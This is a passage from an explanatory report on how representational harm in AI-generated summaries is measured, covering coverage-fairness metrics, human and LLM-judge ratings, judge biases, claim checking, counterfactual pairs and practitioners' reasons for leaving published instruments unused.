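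Suppose four of six hotel reviewers praise the view and the breakfast. Of the other two, one complains about slow lifts and thin walls, and the other about cold showers and rude staff. A summary that mentions all six points once would satisfy most readers. But only a third of its points are positive, compared with two-thirds of the reviews, so it fails the 80% test. To pass, it would have to repeat some of the praise or drop some of the complaints. A summary can also convey the balance of opinion by saying that "most guests" loved the view, but those two words barely change the share of positive text.

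Equal Coverage, the paper's measure for single summaries, avoids this problem. GPT-3.5 first splits the summary into simple statements. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, then checks each statement against each document in chunks of up to 100 words and keeps the highest probability. Averaging these probabilities gives *c<sub>k</sub>* for the documents of group *k* and *c* for all documents. With *K* groups, the score is:

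Equal Coverage = (1/*K*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> |*c* − *c<sub>k</sub>*|

In the hotel example, every review supports two of the six statements, so both groups average 1/3 and the score is 0, which is perfectly fair. If the averages were 0.5 for the four positive reviews and 0.2 for the two negative ones, the overall average would be 0.4 and the score would be (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. The 13 language models tested on Amazon reviews scored between 0.068 and 0.088.

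When space is short, Equal Coverage can let a group whose members all say different things take up more of the summary than a group whose members agree. A summary that mentions only the view, the lifts and the showers also scores 0, because every review supports exactly one of its three statements. Yet it omits the breakfast that four of the six guests praised and includes two complaints made by one guest each.

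Coverage Parity, the corresponding measure for a whole collection, also shows which group a system tends to favour. Most of the language models favoured negative product reviews. All of them favoured left-leaning authors in political tweets, but most favoured right-leaning news articles.

Changing the measure can reverse a comparison between models. Earlier work using proportional representation found GPT-4 fairer than GPT-3.5 on political tweets, but Equal Coverage gave the opposite result.

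Human judgements lean towards Equal Coverage, but not decisively. The researchers selected 25 Amazon summaries on which it disagreed with proportional representation, as measured with BARTScore. Raters sided with Equal Coverage on 17 and with proportional representation on 8. The researchers report a significant difference, but under a simple sign test, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The researchers also told raters to list the distinct opinions in the reviews before judging the summary, which encouraged them to think in terms of coverage.

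*Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* uses the two coverage measures to train models. Its method, FairPO, has a model summarize a set of documents and finds the groups that the summary favours and neglects most. It generates a second summary after removing 10% of the documents, all from the favoured group, and a third after removing the same number from the neglected group instead. It then trains the model to prefer the summary with the best Equal Coverage score over the one with the worst. Examples that would correct the model's overall tendency to favour some groups get extra weight.

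| Model | Equal Coverage, before → after | Coverage Parity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.051 → 0.045 | 0.013 → 0.005 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.051 → 0.040 | 0.016 → 0.004 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.051 → 0.042 | 0.014 → 0.005 |

Lower scores mean fairer summaries. Training removed most of the consistent lean but much less of the imbalance within individual summaries. Some improvement was almost certain because training and evaluation used the same measures. Human raters also compared FairPO's summaries with those from models given a more ordinary form of the training, and judged FairPO's fairer in 18 of 30 pairs and the other model's fairer in 9. An LLM judge found little change in fluency, relevance or factual accuracy.

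These coverage measures keep the group-by-group comparison but replace BERTScore with an entailment model, so they can score a reversed claim lower if the model is accurate. The researchers couldn't check its accuracy on reviews or tweets because they knew of no suitable test data, but different entailment models mostly gave correlated results.

### What a group-by-group test requires

An auditor needs reliable labels for the source. Some collections include them, but the Yelp labels in PerspectiveSumm came from an automatic sentiment tool. Huang and colleagues warn that inaccurate labels make their fairness measurements wrong. Random errors tend to hide skew. Suppose two groups each wrote half of the tweets, and a summary fails the 80% test because it draws 65% of its content from one group and 35% from the other. If a fifth of each group's tweets are mislabeled, the shares appear to be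 59% and 41%, and the summary passes.

In their study of political news, Huang and colleagues labelled the summaries instead, but this doesn't avoid the problem, because the result then depends on how well the classifier recognises political leanings.

Evaluators also have to choose between proportional and equal representation, and the same summary can be fair by one standard and unfair by the other. The labels must describe the characteristic that matters, because a summary can balance positive and negative reviews exactly and still quote only men.

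Finally, the texts have to fit within BERTScore's length limit. For common models such as BERT and RoBERTa, the limit is 510 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to the software's PyPI download page, *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*. Combining all of one group's comments into a single text can easily exceed the limit, and BERTScore would then ignore any complaint near the end. PerspectiveSumm had to use word matching alone for complete court and debate transcripts. Splitting each group's text into shorter chunks, as Equal Coverage does with documents, would keep the whole text in the comparison, but the auditor would have to decide how to combine the chunks' scores.

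## Which other methods detect these harms, and how reliable are they?

The most direct way to learn whether a summary misrepresents people is to ask them. This is slow and expensive, so researchers often use an LLM judge instead, which is a large language model prompted to rate the summary. Other methods each check for one kind of fault, such as a claim the source doesn't support. Like ROUGE and BERTScore, all of these methods need to be tested on cases where the right answer is known.

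### Asking people whether a summary represents them

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from US residents, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tariffs, tipping and refugees. Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarized sets of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one question and rated a summary from 1 to 5 for how well it reflected their view. They also rated how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The dataset is called DeliberationBank.

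The raters were not the people whose opinions the models had summarized. A low rating could mean that the model had dropped the rater's view, or that nobody in the source had expressed it. The ratings therefore measure how well a summary represents the views of a member of the public, which is slightly different from how fairly it represents its sources.

The researchers gave LLM judges the same opinions and summaries that the human raters saw and asked for the same ratings. Without worked examples in the prompt, no judge's correlation with the human ratings exceeded 0.4. Correlations were highest for representativeness and policy approval, at around 0.30 to 0.35. Adding five worked examples raised GPT-5's correlation on representativeness to 0.42.

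Part of the problem may be that the human ratings are hard to predict. Only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary, and two people with the same opinion might well have given different ratings. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with human annotators on material from 14 earlier studies. In the seven studies where people agreed fairly well (0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect), all but the oldest model agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. In the seven where people agreed at only 0.28, the same models agreed with them at 0.29 to 0.44. A low correlation can therefore result from a subjective task as well as from a poor judge.

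DeliberationJudge, a much smaller model trained on DeliberationBank's human ratings, predicted them better than the LLM judges did, so the ratings are at least somewhat more predictable than the judges' results suggest. Its average correlation with the ratings was about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its lead was smaller on representativeness, the measure closest to representational harm, where its rank correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.37 for GPT-5 with five examples.

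The test also favoured DeliberationJudge. Six people rated each summary, and the researchers randomly assigned 80% of the ratings to training and 20% to testing. Almost every summary in the test must therefore have appeared in training too, with other people's ratings. When the researchers tried two new topics, school phone bans and flexible work, the correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.20 for representativeness and from 0.44 to 0.05 for informativeness. Such a judge is meant to avoid the expense of collecting human ratings, but anyone using one on a new topic would probably have to collect new ratings first.

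### Do summaries represent minority opinions less well?

The same researchers used DeliberationJudge to check whether summaries neglect minority opinions. They collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives, and defined "minority" in two ways. The subjective definition covered people who said their opinion differed from most Americans'. For the objective definition, the researchers used software to look for opinions whose meaning was unusual among those with the same stance or topic.

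Minority opinions generally scored lower for representativeness under both definitions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap for self-described minorities was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For opinions that the software picked out, the gap averaged 0.03 and 0.04, respectively. The researchers repeated the automatic test on all ten original questions and found an average gap of 0.036, compared with 0.001 for randomly chosen opinions. This gap is consistent but small, equivalent to about 0.3 points on the raters' five-point scale.

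These scores come from DeliberationJudge, and people with minority opinions did not rate the summaries themselves. The random comparison shows that group size didn't cause the gap, but the judge still could have. It may be worse at recognising unusual opinions in a summary because it saw few like them in training.

The two definitions also picked out mostly different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. The software flagged someone who used AI to help make kombucha, which a summary could leave out without harming anyone. One person who said their own view was unusual had talked to AI about post-traumatic stress and felt alone, although many others also described using AI for support. The results suggest that summaries neglect unusual opinions, but they do not show that summaries neglect social groups such as disabled people, because neither definition refers to a social group.

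### Which humans should a judge agree with?

Developers usually validate an LLM judge by checking its agreement with human ratings, but the result can depend heavily on which humans they ask. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had each rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The ratings from one judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

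Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. But the experts' ratings predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge's did. Which system wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowd's, no more than would be expected by chance. The crowd's ratings depended more on the article being summarized than on the system.

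*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) likewise found that two LLM judges agreed with expert ratings more than crowd ratings did on coherence, consistency and relevance. Neither study shows that the experts were right. In Narayanan's data, the experts, unlike the crowdworkers, had a second round in which they could see each other's scores. Nobody asked either panel whether a summary misportrayed anyone. The people described in the summaries would be a third panel for that question, and a judge that agrees with experts on fluency could still disagree with that panel.

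### What sways an LLM judge

LLM judges also react to features unrelated to quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models summarized 200 *Guardian* science articles, and four judges chose between pairs of summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, although it was typically only 13 or 14 words longer. When the researchers held every summary to about 10% of its article's length, the longer one won 57%.

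Adding a neglected group's view usually makes a summary longer. A judge might therefore prefer the fairer summary because of its length, and might prefer a padded one just as readily.

The order of the summaries affected the judges' choices even between summaries of equal length. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and in 24% to 53% of pairs it chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Random choice would give 50%. The judges mostly favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt. Allowing ties and having the judges consider each criterion separately reduced the inconsistency by 44% to 65%. These figures measure consistency, so a judge could improve on them while consistently choosing the wrong summary.

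The summaries in each pair were very similar, which probably made the problem worse. An auditor would face the same difficulty when comparing two summaries that differ only in how they describe one person.

*Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an LLM judge's preference varies with word overlap, which bears on whether such judges escape the faults of ROUGE. Nine judges with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters chose between a human and a machine summary of the same text. The human summaries had 95 to 105 words, and the researchers asked for machine summaries of about 100. They measured overlap as the average of two ROUGE scores and two scores from BLEU, a similar word-matching metric. They counted a choice only if the judge chose the same summary when the order was swapped.

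The judges rarely chose the human summary, however many words it shared with the machine summary. All but the smallest model chose the machine summary more often when the two shared fewer words. When they shared many words, the judges more often changed their choice after the summaries switched order.

ROUGE has the opposite tendency. These judges don't share it, but they may instead favor the way language models write. That would matter if, for instance, a community group's own summary of a public meeting were scored against a machine-generated one.

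Another possible explanation is that the machine summaries were better. The researchers collected no independent quality ratings that could rule this out, and Zarei and colleagues cite earlier work in which people often preferred machine summaries to the reference summaries in news collections. Fang and colleagues also obtained their high-overlap summaries differently, by telling models to rephrase the human summary and keep its long phrases. The rephrased summary says almost the same thing as the human one, so a judge has little reason to prefer either. Larger judges might also behave differently. The study shows that a judge isn't necessarily neutral just because it doesn't depend on wording the way ROUGE does, but it didn't test whether the judges notice when a summary leaves out a group.

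### Models that sort the same comments differently

Before a US federal agency adopts a regulation, it usually publishes a proposal and invites comments, which can number in the millions. According to *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), at least seven agencies report using AI tools to help analyse them. If a tool sorts the comments into themes, those themes largely determine what officials see.

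*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium on 1,260 comments about a proposed rule that would require shops accepting food stamps to stock a wider range of staple foods. Each model labelled every comment as supporting or opposing the rule and named its main argument in a word or two. The researchers repeated this with five versions of the prompt.

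On 150 comments that the researchers had labelled, the models identified support or opposition correctly 93% to 96% of the time on average. But they disagreed widely about the arguments. GPT-5.4 produced an average of 237 different themes and Mistral 137. Changing the model altered the themes more than changing the prompt did. Two runs of the same model with different prompts had an average of 13% of their combined theme labels in common, compared with only 3% for runs of different models.

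The researchers then gave the models 17 categories that nutrition experts had developed for the same set of comments.

| How the four models classified a comment | Own themes | Experts' categories |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Disagreed on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

Najera and colleagues argue that the experts' categories suppressed the disagreement without resolving it. The accuracy figures support this argument and show that agreement on a category doesn't mean it is correct. With the categories, the models still judged support or opposition correctly at least 91% of the time, but they chose the right theme only 41% (Mistral) to 70% (Gemini) of the time.

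The disagreement over the models' own themes is probably less serious than 78.3% suggests. In one comment, a convenience store worker feared that perishable food would spoil. The models labelled its main argument "small store burden", "inventory waste" and, twice, "small business impact". These labels differ in emphasis, but all could be right.

The study proposes using disagreement among the models to decide which comments a person should read. This is sensible for an agency with too few staff to read everything, but the method can't find an argument that every model misses. The researchers also had one person label 40 comments, then revise the labels after seeing the models' versions. The person changed 21 labels, and nine of the new labels expressed an idea that no model had proposed in the first round. One annotator and 40 comments give only a rough indication of what the models overlook.

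### Smaller questions with clearer answers

Automatic checks tend to agree better with people when the question is narrow and the answer is in the text. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) asked three yes-or-no questions about notes on 522 support cases: whether they covered the customer's problem, recorded what the company had promised, and were true to the conversation. A judge based on GPT-4o matched an expert auditor's answers better than ordinary human annotators did on almost every measure.

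Coverage is harder to judge on a scale, but models do reasonably well. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026), three people scored how well summaries covered the content of videos. Each pair of people's scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.78, and a model's scores correlated with the three people's average at 0.71. Such a model could help compare how well a summary covers each group's contributions, although the study did not test this use.

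Of these methods, claim checking has the best evidence for finding invented facts. A program splits a summary into simple statements and uses a model to judge whether the source supports each one. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) had clinicians review 20 of these judgments about hospital records. They agreed with all ten "supported" judgments and nine of the ten "unsupported" ones. With so few cases, the true agreement rate for "unsupported" judgments could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

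*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested a similar check on claims that cited videos. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with two annotators 90% and 95% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 82% and 94% of the time. The 82% was partly due to 12 claims that GPT-5.2 rejected and one annotator accepted, apparently because the model was stricter about exaggeration. That strictness could help find misportrayals such as the phrase "hatred for white people" in one life-story summary, which exaggerated something the interviewee had said.

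A claim check can't detect when a summary leaves out a group's complaint, because everything that remains may be true. It would also pass "first female executive" if the woman really was the first, even if the same model never mentioned that a man was the first to do something.

Counterfactual pairs can find this second kind of fault, provided the pairs are sound. A program that swaps gender words has to choose, for example, whether "her" should become "him" or "his". *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a program that chooses based on the neighbouring words and can get rare constructions wrong. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of medical triage, left out pregnancy, prostate problems and other conditions where a swap would make no medical sense. It also included pairs in which one Black woman's name replaced another's. Changes in the output for those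 pairs show how much the model reacts to a new name alone, which helps to separate bias from general sensitivity to wording.

Someone still has to decide whether a difference between two outputs is harmful, and a model may be able to help. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave model judges pairs of image descriptions, one written after a neutral prompt and one after a prompt that mentioned a disability. The judges had to say whether the second description added a stereotype, an unsupported interpretation or a different framing, and quote the words responsible. The study reports substantial to near-perfect agreement with human annotators. This task was much easier than rating a summary on its own, because the judges had a comparison text and could point to particular words. The method still needs testing on summaries, since the study used image descriptions.

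### A check for neglected topics

An auditor may not know which groups or topics a summary neglects. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) treats choosing statements for a summary as an election in which the source statements are the voters. The method uses vectors from a language model to estimate which of the chosen statements each voter would approve of, then calculates a notional budget for each voter. This budget tends to be lower for voters that the summary represents poorly.

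In a test with six topics, statements about infrastructure and transit were under-represented and had the lowest average budget, at 0.12. The two over-represented topics had averages between 0.25 and 0.36. The calculation needs neither a reference summary nor labels for people's identities, although someone has to group the statements by topic to interpret the result. It also uses vectors to estimate who would approve of what, and the researchers noticed some odd approvals. If the vectors for "safe" and "unsafe" aren't reliably different, the calculation might treat praise as a good representation of a complaint.

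### Why published instruments go unused

Researchers have published many datasets, metrics and tools for measuring representational harm, but the people who evaluate commercial systems seldom use them. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of the interviews with 12 practitioners that *Gaps Between Research and Practice* reported. The practitioners knew of many such instruments, but at most two of them used any one instrument.

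All 12 had rejected at least one instrument because they doubted its usefulness. One had found that many examples in a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate-speech detection merely contained words about gender. Others had found mislabelled examples. Half were uncomfortable using public benchmarks because the answers might have been in a model's training data.

Even a sound instrument may not suit the product being tested. A list of racial stereotypes collected from the general public may have little to do with what a workplace assistant writes, and several practitioners had built their own tests for this reason. The scores can also be hard to interpret. One practitioner described getting a score without knowing what score would indicate a problem. An auditor who found a BERTScore gap of 0.02 between two groups would have the same difficulty. Harvey and colleagues recommend that designers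 publish the range of scores their instrument gives on well-known datasets and explain what a particular score means.

Some obstacles to using these methods are unrelated to their quality. Companies may forbid staff to send customers' data to an outside tool, or a dataset's licence may prohibit commercial use. One practitioner's employer wanted a short list of cases that must never fail, as in ordinary software testing. Such a list is hard to extract from a large benchmark. Several practitioners said they gave low priority to measuring harms they didn't know how to fix.

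None of the 12 reported rejecting an instrument because it gave inconsistent results. Harvey and colleagues suspect that most instruments had already failed for other reasons before anyone checked their consistency. Developers could easily skip this check with LLM judges too. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 36 of 49 healthcare studies using LLM judges had not tested them for any bias, and only one had tested for demographic bias.

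The interviews, conducted in mid-2024, can't show how common these problems are. The researchers emailed 73 potential participants they didn't know and interviewed one of them. They recruited the rest mainly through contacts and social media, and people who had struggled with the instruments may have been more willing to talk.

### Matching the method to the harm

Detecting altered tone requires measuring sentiment towards each named person separately, because a summary can be neutral overall but hostile to one person. The entity sentiment measure that Huang and colleagues used for political news does this, but only for the two most frequently mentioned names, so it would miss a suspect or victim who appears once. None of their attempts to make summaries fairer reliably improved this measure. This may be because tone towards individuals is hard to correct, or because the classifier is too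 imprecise to detect an improvement.

Having experts or the people described read the summaries is the only method here that can find a harm nobody thought to look for. The psychologists who read the life-story summaries found serious omissions, although they agreed with each other only moderately.

| Harm | Method | What it needs | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group's views are missing | Group-by-group coverage | Reliable group labels and a standard for fair shares | The matching method and threshold can change the verdict; wrong labels can hide skew |
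| People are described differently because of their identity | Counterfactual pairs | Access to the summarizer, many matched texts and a control for rewording | Swaps can produce wrong pronouns or implausible cases; a difference isn't necessarily harmful |
| Facts are invented, reversed or exaggerated | Checks of claims against the source | The full source and a model that compares it with each claim | Agreement with people was 82% to 95% in small tests; omissions and true but stereotyped details go unnoticed |
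| The tone towards a person changes | Sentiment towards named people | Correctly matched names and a classifier that judges tone towards one person | Rarely mentioned people may be skipped; a positive tone can come from playing down someone's illness |
| Any of these, or a harm nobody anticipated | Reading by experts or those described | Several readers, the source and time | Readers disagree, different panels can reach different verdicts, and samples are usually small |
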